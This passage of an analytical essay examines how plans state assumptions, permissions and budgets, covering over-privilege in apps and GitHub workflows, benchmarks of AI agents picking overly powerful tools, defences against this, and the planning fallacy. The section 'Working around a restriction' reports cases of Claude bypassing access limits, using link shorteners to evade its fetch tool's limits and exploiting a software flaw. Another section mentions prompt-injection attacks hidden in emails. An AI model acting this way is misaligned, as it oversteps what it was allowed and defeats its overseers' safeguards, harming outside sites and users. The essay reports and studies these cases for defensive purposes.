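They tried this on the Army's concept for fighting wars up to 15 years ahead. From the documents and talks with the people who wrote them, they identified 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. They printed a sample of nine and judged that only the implicit ones in the sample were arguably important. The assumption that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective passed their test, because the concept would be in serious trouble if they weren't. The assumption that the Army would fight alongside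 other nations' forces failed, since its operations would stay the same if it fought alone. An organisation that reviews only its written assumptions may therefore be checking the less important ones. Ariane 5's source code likewise didn't record the important belief about the rocket's horizontal velocity.

Dewar and colleagues accept that it is "clearly not possible to know when you have them all". They suggest repeating the exercise to improve the list over time, and including doubtful items at first. But the list can become too long, and they consider 2,000 assumptions clearly too many. Planners should shorten it only with the organisation's leaders or on their authority. So for the shop, the agent should propose the list and the owner should decide what to cross off.

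### Does it work?

There is little evidence that assumption-based planning works. Dewar and colleagues wrote that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works, and that following one plan over time wouldn't either, unless a competing plan ran in parallel. They proposed a more modest test, whether planners find the method useful, and judged it a success by that measure because the Army's doctrine and personnel planners had used it. They considered its usefulness outside the Army unsettled. A RAND team including Lempert, Trujillo and Dewar later applied the method in *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*. These uses show that the method can be applied to real plans, but not that it improves them.

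According to RAND's summary of *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), unwelcome surprises can often be traced to an assumption that an organisation's leaders hadn't anticipated or had forgotten they were making. That is plausible, but it is easy to find the faulty assumption after a failure and harder to pick it out beforehand from many others that will turn out to be true.

A better test would use plans whose outcomes are known but hidden from the participants. People or language models would list the most important assumptions in each plan, and the researchers would count how often the list included the one that failed. They would also have to limit the list's length, since a list of 2,000 assumptions would probably include it.

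The kitchen experiment by Lu, Zhang and Zhang comes fairly close to this for language models, because prompting GPT-5.4 to look for hazards reduced its latent failures. But the simulator could count only the hazards its designers had thought to include, so a plan that passed might still have contained other hazards.

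## Do software makers request more permissions than they need?

Unlike lists of assumptions, which are almost always too short, lists of permissions tend to be too long because developers notice a missing permission much sooner than an unused one. A program that lacks a permission it needs fails when it first tries the forbidden operation, and the developer adds the permission. An unused permission doesn't stop the program from working, so nobody has a reason to look for it.

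Over-privilege is security researchers' term for the gap between the permissions a program requests and those it uses. It breaks the rule of least privilege, that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. The extra permissions do no harm while the program behaves as intended, but a bug can make the program misuse them, and an attacker who takes over the program can misuse them too.

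### Who writes the list and who approves it

The developer of an Android app lists its permissions, such as reading the contacts or sending text messages, in the app's manifest. When the app calls a protected function, a separate system process checks whether the app has the permission and refuses the call if it doesn't. Felt, Chin and colleagues explained in *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011) that the check has to happen in a separate process because an app can bypass any check in its own copy of Android's code library.

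A browser extension's manifest lists the browser features the extension requests, such as bookmarks, and the websites whose pages it may read or change. An extension that changes the colours of one news site needs access only to that site. But its developer can request access to every site with a single line, and the user then sees a warning that the extension can read and change data on all websites.

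GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, runs automated workflows, for example to test each proposed change. A workflow consists of jobs, and a job consists of steps, many of which run code written by outsiders. Every job gets a temporary credential for the project's repository, where its code is stored. In April 2021, GitHub announced that a project's maintainers could list the credential's permissions in the workflow file, each as "read", "write" or "none" (GitHub, 2021). Any permission they leave off the list is set to "none". If they write no list, the repository's default setting applies.

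| Manifest | Who writes it | Who approves it | What the system enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android app | The app's developer | The user, for the whole list at installation until 2015, and since then for each sensitive permission when the app asks | Android refuses protected calls without the permission |
| Browser extension | The extension's developer | The user, at installation or when the extension asks for more | The browser blocks protected features and websites that the user hasn't approved |
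| GitHub workflow | The project's maintainers | Usually the same maintainers | GitHub rejects requests that the job's credential doesn't cover |

The GitHub list applies to a whole job, so even an accurate list can give a step permissions it doesn't need. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) describes a job with three steps. The first downloads the code, the second finds which files a proposed change affects, and the third checks those files and comments on the proposal. Only the third step needs write access to proposals, but all three have it. An attacker who controls the second step's code could use that access to approve a malicious change.

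The Granite system keeps the real credential away from the steps and forwards only the requests that each step's policy allows. In tests on 46 popular repositories, every job behaved as before except one that Granite blocked by design, and steps took 7.9% longer on average. In 42 over-privileged jobs, about 83% of the steps that had write access lost it.

### Measuring the gap

Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, lists the permissions that the code could use. Usage logs list the permissions that the program did use over some period. Let R be the permissions a program requests, S the ones static analysis finds, and U the ones in the logs. The two estimates of over-privilege are then

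R − S and R − U.

If the analysis finds every protected call, U is contained in S, so the logs always show at least as much over-privilege as the analysis does. The true figure should lie between the two, because static analysis underestimates over-privilege by counting code that never runs in practice, while logs overestimate it by missing code that hasn't run yet.

For example, when the step that finds changed files runs on a proposed change, it gets the list from GitHub, which requires permission to read proposals. For any other event, it compares the files itself and needs no permission. In a workflow that never handles proposals, static analysis of the step's code would still count that permission as necessary, but a log would correctly show that it was never used.

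But suppose the shop's agent has a routine that switches the application back to the old database if the new one fails. That routine would not run during ten successful trial moves, so the log would not show the permissions it needs. If the owner removed every unused permission, the agent could no longer switch back, and the owner would only find out when the new database first failed.

GitHub (2023) offers a tool of this kind. It records a workflow's requests to GitHub, recommends the smallest set of permissions that would cover them, and can combine results from several runs. GitHub acknowledges that it is hard to find all the permissions a complicated workflow needs, because the steps that run depend on what succeeds and what fails.

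If static analysis misses a call, it can also make the opposite mistake and report a permission as unnecessary when the app needs it. Many Android apps use reflection, which means they work out a function's name while running and then call the function. The analysis may miss such a call if it can't determine the name.

### Android apps in 2010

Felt, Chin and colleagues built a static analysis tool called Stowaway. Android's documentation stated the required permissions for only 78 functions, so they tested Android itself and found permission checks on 1,259. They then examined 940 apps, most of which were among the top free apps in October 2010.

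Stowaway flagged 323 of the 900 apps in the automatic analysis (36%) as over-privileged. It also flagged 18 apps in a separate sample of 40, and the researchers confirmed 17 of them by hand. It flagged 53% of the apps whose reflection it couldn't resolve, perhaps partly because it missed calls in them. Excluding these apps and allowing for false alarms, Felt and colleagues estimated that about 30% of apps were over-privileged.

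Most of these apps didn't request much more than they needed. Of the over-privileged apps with no unresolved reflection, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues took this as a sign that developers were trying to request the right permissions and getting them wrong, partly because of the poor documentation. They found several kinds of mistake:

- Developers confused permissions with similar names, such as the ones for checking the network and checking the wifi.
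- They requested permissions for work that another app did for them. Of the apps that requested the camera unnecessarily, 81% simply opened the phone's own camera app, which has its own permission.
- They copied wrong advice from message boards, or forgot to remove a permission they had needed only for testing.

Some developers may also have requested unneeded permissions on purpose. At the time, Android didn't automatically install updates that requested new permissions, so a developer who might need a permission later had a reason to request it from the start. The study couldn't determine how many did so.

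These numbers are for apps on a long-outdated version of Android, but the causes probably still apply wherever developers have to guess which permission a function needs.

### Where the 99.8% comes from

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, worry that AI agents often choose more powerful tools than a task needs. To show that least privilege is rare in practice, they quote two figures: 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged, and cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

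For *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) collected 447,238 workflows and found that only 900 (0.2%) had the field that lists permissions. The other 99.8% ran with GitHub's default, which at the time was write access. Koishybayev and colleagues counted all of these as over-privileged because they hold that such workflows should generally only read the code.

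So the 99.8% is the share of workflows whose maintainers hadn't changed the default. It doesn't measure which permissions the workflows used, and some must have needed write access. The researchers found their repositories by searching for events that workflows had caused on GitHub, which favours workflows that do more than read. GitHub had introduced the permissions field only about three months before their search period ended, so many maintainers had probably never heard of it.

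Later studies give lower figures. In *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows*, Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2025) found no permissions list in 71% of 382 workflows from active Java, Python and C++ projects. They assume that a workflow without a list has write access, but GitHub (2023) made read-only access the default for most new repositories, without changing the default for existing ones. Some of the 71% may therefore have had read-only access.

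Moazen and colleagues classed 46.3% of 12,915 jobs from the most popular repositories as over-privileged. This is the best of the three figures for judging how common the problem is now, at least in well-known projects. The three figures don't form a trend, because the researchers sampled different projects and counted different things.

The default seems to matter more than maintainers' decisions. Abrokwah and Ghaleb also found that 96% of workflows set no time limit on their jobs, although GitHub's default lets a stuck job run for six hours. Changing a default is therefore likely to reduce over-privilege more than asking maintainers to write better permission lists.

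### Where the 1% comes from

Parkinson and colleagues attribute the cloud figure to a vendor and cite a Microsoft blog post (2023). The post summarises Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which is based on more than 500 risk assessments and recommends a Microsoft product for managing permissions. The organisations assessed may well have had more trouble with permissions than others.

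The report counts "identities", which include programs, virtual machines and scripts as well as people. Two of its other findings explain much of the 1%. More than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the past 90 days, and more than half were "super admins", with every permission on every resource. The main cloud platforms have over 40,000 permissions between them, so someone who held them all and used as many as 400 of them would still be using only 1%.

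Other figures also show low use of permissions, though they aren't easy to compare. In an earlier edition of the report, Microsoft (2021) stated that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) stated that 2% of 51,000 permissions were used. Dark Reading quoted a figure of 5.3% from Permiso, which also sells cloud security.

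Cloud accounts almost certainly hold far more permissions than they use. But the 1% figure is weak evidence of how well people write permission lists, because it includes super admins, who have every permission, and inactive accounts, which need none. Deleting abandoned accounts would help more than trimming their permissions.

### Do people read what they approve?

A manifest could still protect users if they read it and rejected apps that requested too much. Felt, Ha and colleagues tested this in *Android Permissions*, in studies published in 2012. At the time, Android showed the whole list of permissions before installation, and users could only accept all of it or cancel.

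In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17% said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people choose and install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who didn't look said they used to. They may have grown tired of permission warnings, since about 90% of apps showed one.

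Reading the list didn't guarantee understanding it. In the survey, 302 people answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allow, and only eight got all three right. An answer counted as right only if the person ticked every correct option and no wrong one, though 53% of answers included at least one correct option. Some of the confusion came from the screen itself. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card (32%) as knew it let the app make calls (35%). In another survey, Struse, Seifert and colleagues (2012) found that over a third of Android users couldn't identify what "Full Internet Access" meant.

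Felt, Ha and colleagues initially got one of their own questions wrong because they assumed that an app needed permission to see or delete the phone's photos. They later discovered that any app could do so without permission. An app's manifest lists permissions only for what the system protects, so an app that requests few permissions may still be able to do a lot.

A minority did use the list. Five of the 25 people in the laboratory study could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions, and six had read about permissions in reviews or news articles. The researchers suggested that careful users could protect others by writing reviews.

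In 2015, Android 6.0 began asking for sensitive permissions while the app runs. An app must still declare them in its manifest, but the user can now refuse a request, such as one for location, and keep the app. The timing also helps users judge a request. Asking for the camera makes sense when someone has just pressed a button to scan a receipt, but looks odd when a torch app has just opened. Researchers can also study each decision separately. Cao (2020), for example, followed 1,780 people in ten countries for 30 days and recorded which requests they granted or refused and which ones they expected apps to make.

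The change also means that users answer more questions and never have to look at the whole list, so they may not notice when an app asks for their contacts one day and the microphone a few days later. Users of AI agents also face frequent requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been reasonable.

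### What a manifest does even when it is too broad

A manifest limits the damage a program can do even if nobody reads it, though a super admin's permissions set no such limit. Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions, and an app with four it didn't need still lacked most of the others. If the app didn't have permission to send text messages, an attacker who took it over couldn't use it to run up a bill by sending them. The GitHub job that checks files could approve a bad change, but it had only read access to the code, so an attacker couldn't have used its credential to alter the code directly.

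Programs can also compare manifests, which is useful because few people read them. Stowaway compared each app's permission list with its code. GitHub's tool compares the permissions a workflow needs with those it requests, and Android compared each new version's list with the old one before updating an app automatically. The last comparison is simple but valuable, because a calculator update that newly requests access to contacts deserves a closer look even if nobody knows exactly which permissions a calculator needs.

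A manifest also leaves a record. A GitHub permissions list is stored in the project's history, where anyone investigating an attack can see which jobs had write access and who gave it to them. Investigators need usage logs to learn what the attacker did with that access.

Moazen and colleagues describe two attacks that show that restricting permissions limits only the access the list covers. In the first, malicious code packages ran inside workflows, stole secrets, and used the job's write access to publish them in the victims' own repositories. Read-only access would have blocked that route. In the second, in March 2025, an attacker took over the real version of the step that finds changed files, putting an estimated 23,000 repositories at risk. The malicious code searched the machine's memory for passwords and keys and printed them in the workflow's logs. Many of those keys were for other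 services, and GitHub's permissions list doesn't control them.

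## Do AI agents take more permission than they need?

Stowaway could check an Android app's permission list because the app's code determines which protected functions it can call. A language-model agent chooses its calls while it works, so there is no such code to compare with the list. The permissions it needs are also hard to declare in advance, because several tools can often handle the same request and the agent's later steps depend on what it finds.

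Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this in their proposal for "elastic least privilege". A coding assistant connected to GitHub with one common type of access token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. If the user then asks it to fix a failing build, it also needs to write code, and the job after that may involve a different repository. A list of permissions that covers all three jobs gives the assistant more access than it needs for any one of them.

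The same thing can happen within one job. If the shop's loading program fails, the agent may need to read an error log on a server that isn't in the plan.

### Picking the more powerful tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often agents make what they call over-privileged tool selections. A selection is over-privileged if a tool with a lower privilege level could complete the task and the agent hasn't yet ruled that tool out.

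The benchmark has 544 simulated scenarios, each with one task and six tools. All six tools can complete the task, but three have broader access, make more lasting changes or bypass safeguards. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the personnel system's ordinary form, or it can write directly to the database and skip the usual checks. Two language models and two human reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient, since otherwise choosing a more powerful one might be sensible. The agent has five turns, and the ordinary tools return temporary errors that have nothing to do with permissions, such as a lost connection.

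Six of the 11 agents chose a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of the scenarios. The rates ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Agents did this much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two ordinary tools in 35.

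Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models. Two Qwen models chose a powerful tool too early in 57% and 63% of scenarios when the ordinary tools returned errors, but used a powerful tool in only 8% and 6% without the errors. The headline rates therefore apply when the ordinary tools are failing, which probably doesn't happen very often in most workplaces.

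The rates also depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B overreached in 56% of scenarios in the original study but 13% in the rerun, and DeepSeek-v3.2's rate fell from 32% to 19%. Using the rerun's figures, these two of the six agents would no longer be above 30%.

### Reading more than the request needs

Agents can also overreach with tools that only read data. If a customer asks a banking agent for the balance of a current account, one call is enough, but the agent may also fetch the customer's transactions, savings and card details.

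In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 720 requests in eight areas, including banking, healthcare and travel. For each request, they divided the number of tools the agent called by the smallest number that would satisfy the request's literal wording. A ratio above 1 usually means the agent made unnecessary calls. The models' average ratios ranged from 1.18 to 2.39.

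The wording of the request mattered most. Each request had precise, moderate and vague versions that needed the same tools. The agents made almost no unnecessary calls on the precise versions, but 2.7 times as many calls as necessary on the vague ones.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a tradeoff between two errors. Suppose an unnecessary call costs c⁺ and leaving out a necessary one costs c⁻. An agent that minimises its expected cost should make every call whose probability of being necessary is above

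τ = c⁺ / (c⁺ + c⁻).

If leaving out a necessary call is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the threshold τ is 0.1, so the agent makes any call that has more than a 10% chance of being necessary. When a request is vague, more tools pass that threshold. This explanation fits the results, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim that models calculate this way.

The literal standard is strict, and users may welcome some of the extra calls. Human raters considered 71% of 340 extra calls unwanted and 12% wanted. The unwanted share was 93% for precise requests and 64% for vague ones.

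Wording also affects which skill an agent picks. A skill is a document that tells an agent how to do a certain kind of task and what it may do in the process. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 600 requests about email, online shopping and files. For each request, the model had to choose one of 20 skills with different levels of privilege. When the wording made the necessary level clear, the models failed on 3% to 17% of requests, usually by choosing a skill with too much privilege. When the wording suggested a broader scope than the task needed, they failed on 75% to 87%.

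In a second test, Li and colleagues gave each model the right skill, including its written limits, and asked it to choose the tools. The models failed on 45% to 67% of 1,543 requests. Where a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer inputs, they failed on 75% to 98%. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat stated limits as advice.

That is probably right, but these figures overstate the problem. The second test counts any tool outside the reference set as over-privileged, even if it has no more power than the tools in the set. It also counts empty or unreadable answers as failures, which made up 14.6 of the 62.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5.

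### Asking agents to hold back

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to use the least powerful tool that will work, and to retry a failed tool before trying a stronger one. Another is to label each tool with its privilege level, such as "administer, cost 9/10". Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested both. They also ran a control in which the label gave the tool's typical response time instead, to check that any benefit came from the privilege information and not from the extra text.

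The table shows how often three of the models chose a powerful tool too early, and how often they completed the task without using one.

| What the agent saw | Qwen3.5-397B: too early | Qwen3.5-397B: completed without | DeepSeek-v3.2: too early | DeepSeek-v3.2: completed without | GPT-5.2: too early | GPT-5.2: completed without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 50.9% |
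| Response times | 42.5% | 19.5% | 30.7% | 3.1% | 6.6% | 49.1% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 21.5% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 2.4% | 52.4% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% | 5.0% | 18.8% | 1.5% | 68.9% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 51.1% | 0.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 65.8% |

Labels alone hardly change how many tasks the agent completes without a powerful tool, although they improve the numbers in the "too early" columns. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and switched to the same powerful tool. The benchmark doesn't count that switch as too early, although a second attempt with any of the ordinary tools would have worked. With labels and the instruction, the agent retried the first tool and succeeded.

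The labels in this experiment were also unusually good, because the costs separated ordinary tools from powerful ones in every scenario. Replacing 30% of the costs with random numbers kept most of the benefit on the two models tested. This is reassuring about honest labeling mistakes, but it also suggests that an agent may follow a wrong label, including one written by an attacker.

Avoiding powerful tools can mean completing fewer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 20% of tasks without the extra instruction. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping there would often be right for the shop's owner, though the benchmark counts the task as incomplete. With the instruction, completion rose to 32%, apparently because the model was told to retry.

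Yang and colleagues trained models by rewarding them most for succeeding with ordinary tools and penalising them most for using a powerful tool without first trying an ordinary one. This reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices from 65% to 27%, with almost no change in its scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use. In the rerun, the instruction alone brought the same model down to 30%, and the instruction with labels to 16%. The comparison is rough because the two studies' set-ups differ, but it suggests trying the instruction and labels before resorting to training. Ordinary safety training is no substitute, as it taught one model to refuse most harmful requests while its over-privileged choices rose from 50% to 61%.

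### Asking for a justification

An owner might instead ask the agent to justify every permission. SelfAudit, Zhang and colleagues' method, does this in two steps. The agent first justifies each planned call from the user's words, and then removes the calls it can't justify. They tested the steps separately and together on moderate and vague requests:

| Method | Calls made, relative to the number needed | Necessary calls made | Categories of personal data reached unnecessarily, per request |
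|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 2.28 | 94% | 2.26 |
| Justify only | 2.42 | 96% | 2.46 |
| Remove only | 1.74 | 91% | 1.43 |
| Justify and remove | 1.68 | 89% | 1.29 |

Having agents justify their calls without removing any made them slightly worse, perhaps because a model can write a plausible reason for almost any call. Almost all the benefit came from the removal step. However, the agents also left out more of the necessary calls, and the test didn't check whether the user got a correct answer from the calls that remained. So adding a column of reasons to the shop's permission list would do little unless the agent or the owner also used it to cross items off.

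An exact list of permitted tools in the prompt worked better than any of this. It brought the average ratio down to 0.96, and the agents still made 95% of the necessary calls. But someone had to know in advance exactly which tools to list. When Zhang and colleagues added unnecessary tools to the list, the agents' unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion. Since human-written manifests are often too broad, an agent that receives one will probably use some of the extra permissions.

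### Removing tools from view

All of these remedies depend on the agent's cooperation. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes software that works without it. At each step, the software shows the agent only the tools it needs next and hides a risky tool until a trusted source has authorised its use. For example, an email agent can't call the sending tool until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. In the shop, the tool that switches the application could stay hidden until the record count succeeds, and a tool for deleting the old records would never appear.

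The test was a simulation with 100 tools and an agent programmed to obey any malicious instruction hidden in an email or file. All the attacks succeeded when the agent could see every tool. None succeeded when the risky tools were hidden, and the agent still completed every ordinary task. The attacks also failed against seven real language models. A simpler filter that considered only which tools the task needed let a quarter of the attacks through.

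The settings matter, though. The software chooses the route π with the lowest score,

score(π) = number of steps + λ × total risk,

where a reversible change counts as 1 unit of risk and an irreversible one as 4. With λ at 0.5, it preferred short, risky routes and then hid the tool they needed, because nothing had authorised it. Half the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool failed as a result. With λ at 1 or more, the software took the longer route through authorisation, and all of these tasks succeeded.

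The protection also depends on the tools being described correctly and on attackers being unable to forge an authorisation. If the text of an email could count as confirmation of the recipient, an attacker could write that confirmation in an email. The method doesn't stop the agent from sending the wrong message once it can see the sending tool.

### Deciding permissions at each step

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a system should decide on permission each time an agent calls a tool, instead of granting it once at the start through a broad login. A login shows only that the agent may use a database, for example, but by checking each call the system can also verify that the user has authorised that particular change for that task.

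Each additional check is another chance for the system to refuse a legitimate call. Suppose a check refuses 2% of legitimate calls and a job needs 40 calls. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal is 1 − 0.98<sup>40</sup>, or about 55%. Someone then has to correct the error. Sending every doubtful call to the user avoids some wrong refusals but gives users more requests to answer.

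Elastic least privilege is an attempt to reduce both problems. The agent permanently holds a few permissions and can temporarily borrow others within limits set by its owner. Borrowing uses up points, which refill over time. The agent sees how many points each option uses, so it has a reason to choose a weaker permission and return it early. A separate program issues the permissions and takes them back, whether or not the agent cooperates.

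In the worked example, each minute of read access costs 1 point, write access 3 and administrator access 9. The program multiplies these prices by

s = 1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session has already reached. One such combination is reading untrusted text, reading private data and being able to publish. The first of these gives s = 1.5 and the second s = 3, and the program always refuses the third.

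An agent that has to fix a failing build might start with read access, add write access once it has found the fault, and give up both after 12 minutes, using 93 points. Holding both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240. In a second example, the agent encounters a hidden instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. The program blocks the publishing step and combines the agent's requests for access to 22 more repositories into a single question for the owner.

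The rule against publishing would also stop an agent with a legitimate reason to move private code into a public project, until the owner made an exception. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and present the design as a proposal. The experiment with privilege labels has since tested whether agents respond to seeing how much privilege an action requires, but it did not test the design's points budget or enforcement.

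### Working around a restriction

An agent that meets a refusal may look for another way to do the same thing. The experiments with 544 scenarios don't cover this, because their errors were temporary faults, not refusals. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases, some on US government agency websites. In some, Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

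Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and it withheld many details to protect the organisations involved. These examples can't show how often this happens. In the rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped and reported the problem, but the examples show that Claude doesn't always do so.

The link-shortening cases also show that enforcement can fail when it blocks only one way of doing something. A filter that checks a web address but not where the address leads will miss a shortened link. The shop could make the same mistake by blocking the delete command while leaving the agent a login that can overwrite every record with blanks.

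*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outside websites, but it probably makes the tests less like the work agents do for customers.

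## How accurate are the budgets that people write?

The shop's agent expects the move to take 40 minutes and cost 15 dollars. Human predictions are a standard for judging such an estimate, because researchers have compared many of them with actual results. People usually underestimate how much time and money work will take, even when they have done that kind of work many times.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called this the planning fallacy. They distinguished an internal approach, in which a planner works through the parts of the project, from an external approach based on how long similar projects took. Most people use the internal approach, which tends to produce underestimates because a project can go wrong in many ways. If ten independent delays each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 40%, but a planner who considers them one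 at a time may dismiss them all. People who add a margin for delays rarely add enough, because they stay too close to their first estimate.

### Students and their theses

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis to predict when they would hand it in. They also asked for two other dates, one if everything went as well as it possibly could and one if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates.

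| Prediction | Days predicted | Days taken | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| If everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

On average, the theses took 64% longer than the students' best estimates, not counting four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. The worst-case predictions were less biased but no more accurate. They missed by 23 days on average, about the same as the best estimates, because some were much too long.

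The best estimates were still informative, because students who predicted a later date usually finished later (the correlation was 0.77). Similarly, the shop's owner could use an agent's estimates to choose the quicker of two plans even if both estimates are too low, as long as the errors are similar in size.

In a second study, students predicted when they would finish everyday tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. On average, they were 74% certain of finishing their academic work by the time they had predicted, but finished only 37% of it by then. External deadlines had a strong effect. Students who had one predicted they would finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0, and the work was due in 12.9.

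Buehler and colleagues then asked students to think aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts concerned their plans for the work, 3% concerned possible problems, and 7% concerned past experience. Students who mentioned the past were no more likely to finish on time. But in a later experiment, students who had to connect their past experience with the new prediction did not underestimate how long they would take. Observers who predicted when somebody else would finish overestimated the time.

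Other researchers have since found the same tendency to underestimate in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks, as *Backward planning* summarises.

### Software projects

*A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, by Moløkken and Jørgensen, reports that 60% to 80% of software projects take more effort or time than planned. The average overrun in most surveys was 30% to 40%, though the consultancy Standish Group reported a much higher average cost overrun of 89%. In *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (2014), Jørgensen put the average overrun at about 30% and found little change in accuracy since the 1980s. He doubts that the great improvement suggested by Standish's later reports is real.

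Some of the overrun may come from what people mean by "estimate". A job that should take 40 minutes can easily finish 60 minutes late, but it can't finish 60 minutes early, so the most likely duration is usually lower than the average. A manager who always budgets the most likely duration will therefore overrun on average, even without being optimistic. The shop's owner should ask whether a 40-minute budget gives the agent a 50% or an 80% chance of finishing in time.

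Estimators can also give a range. *Better Sure than Safe*, by Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, discusses ranges that a project manager is, for example, 90% confident will include the true effort. If that confidence is right, the ranges should have 90% coverage, meaning that nine out of ten include the true effort. Jørgensen and Teigen tested this with 12 software professionals and 30 maintenance tasks that other people had already completed. The professionals gave a 90% range for each task and then learned the true effort. Coverage was 64% on the first ten tasks, 70% on the next ten and 81% on the last ten. Feedback helped, but the ranges were still too narrow after 20 tasks.

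The same problem occurs outside software. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give 98% ranges for uncertain quantities, the true value typically falls outside the range more than 25% of the time, instead of 2%. Weather forecasters are an exception. Their ranges for the next day's temperature contained the actual temperature about as often as they should, probably because similar conditions recur and the forecasters learn the result every day.

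One reason people write ranges that are too narrow is that they assume normal conditions without saying so. A range of 35 to 50 minutes for the shop's move may be reasonable if the loading program can handle accented letters, but too narrow given the chance that it can't. So an incomplete list of assumptions also makes the budget less reliable.

It may help if the owner picks a figure, such as an hour, and asks how likely the move is to take longer, instead of asking for a minimum and a maximum.

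### Why do large projects cost more than planned?

In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to cost $7 million and open in 1963. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Famous cases can't show what is typical, so Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl published data on 258 transport projects in 2002. Almost nine out of ten projects cost more than estimated, and the average overrun across all projects was 28% after adjusting for inflation. The overrun averaged 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

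Flyvbjerg and his co-authors concluded that promoters had deliberately understated the costs. They argued that honest mistakes couldn't explain why estimates had not improved in 70 years, although planners had every opportunity to learn. Promoters also had a motive, because a low estimate helps a project win approval.

The lack of improvement is weaker evidence of deliberate understatement than it seems. Software estimates haven't improved much either, and Buehler and colleagues found that people blame their own late finishes on unusual circumstances, which would keep them from learning. The students they studied were also just as optimistic when they knew the researchers would check their predictions, and Kahneman and Tversky note that people often underestimate even when they are penalised for it. So overruns can happen without deliberate understatement, though it may well add to them on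 projects that need political approval.

Overruns can also arise when nobody is optimistic or dishonest. Suppose three contractors bid for a job that will cost $100. Each is equally likely to estimate $80, $100 or $120, so their estimates are right on average. The customer takes the lowest bid. There is a 70% chance that at least one contractor estimates $80, and the lowest bid averages about $87. The customer will usually see an overrun, because the lowest bid tends to come from the contractor who underestimated the most. With ten contractors, the lowest bid would almost always be $80.

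Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau argued in 2013 that a government that chooses transport projects because they look cheap for their benefits will tend to choose ones whose costs were underestimated. Projects whose costs were overestimated are less likely to be built, and unbuilt projects don't appear in the data on final costs.

Selection can't explain the thesis study's result, since every student on the course had to write a thesis. It may explain part of the second study's result, because students chose tasks they intended to finish within a week, and they were more likely to choose a task if they had underestimated how long it would take.

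All three causes probably contribute to overruns on large projects, and their shares are hard to measure from the final costs alone. Each has a different remedy. Penalties for low estimates should discourage deliberate understatement, and comparison with past projects should reduce optimism. To correct for selection, the customer has to expect the winning bid to be too low, even if every bidder is honest and skilled. Drexler's open agency would have the same problem if several planners competed and people chose the plan with the lowest budget.

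### Reference class forecasting

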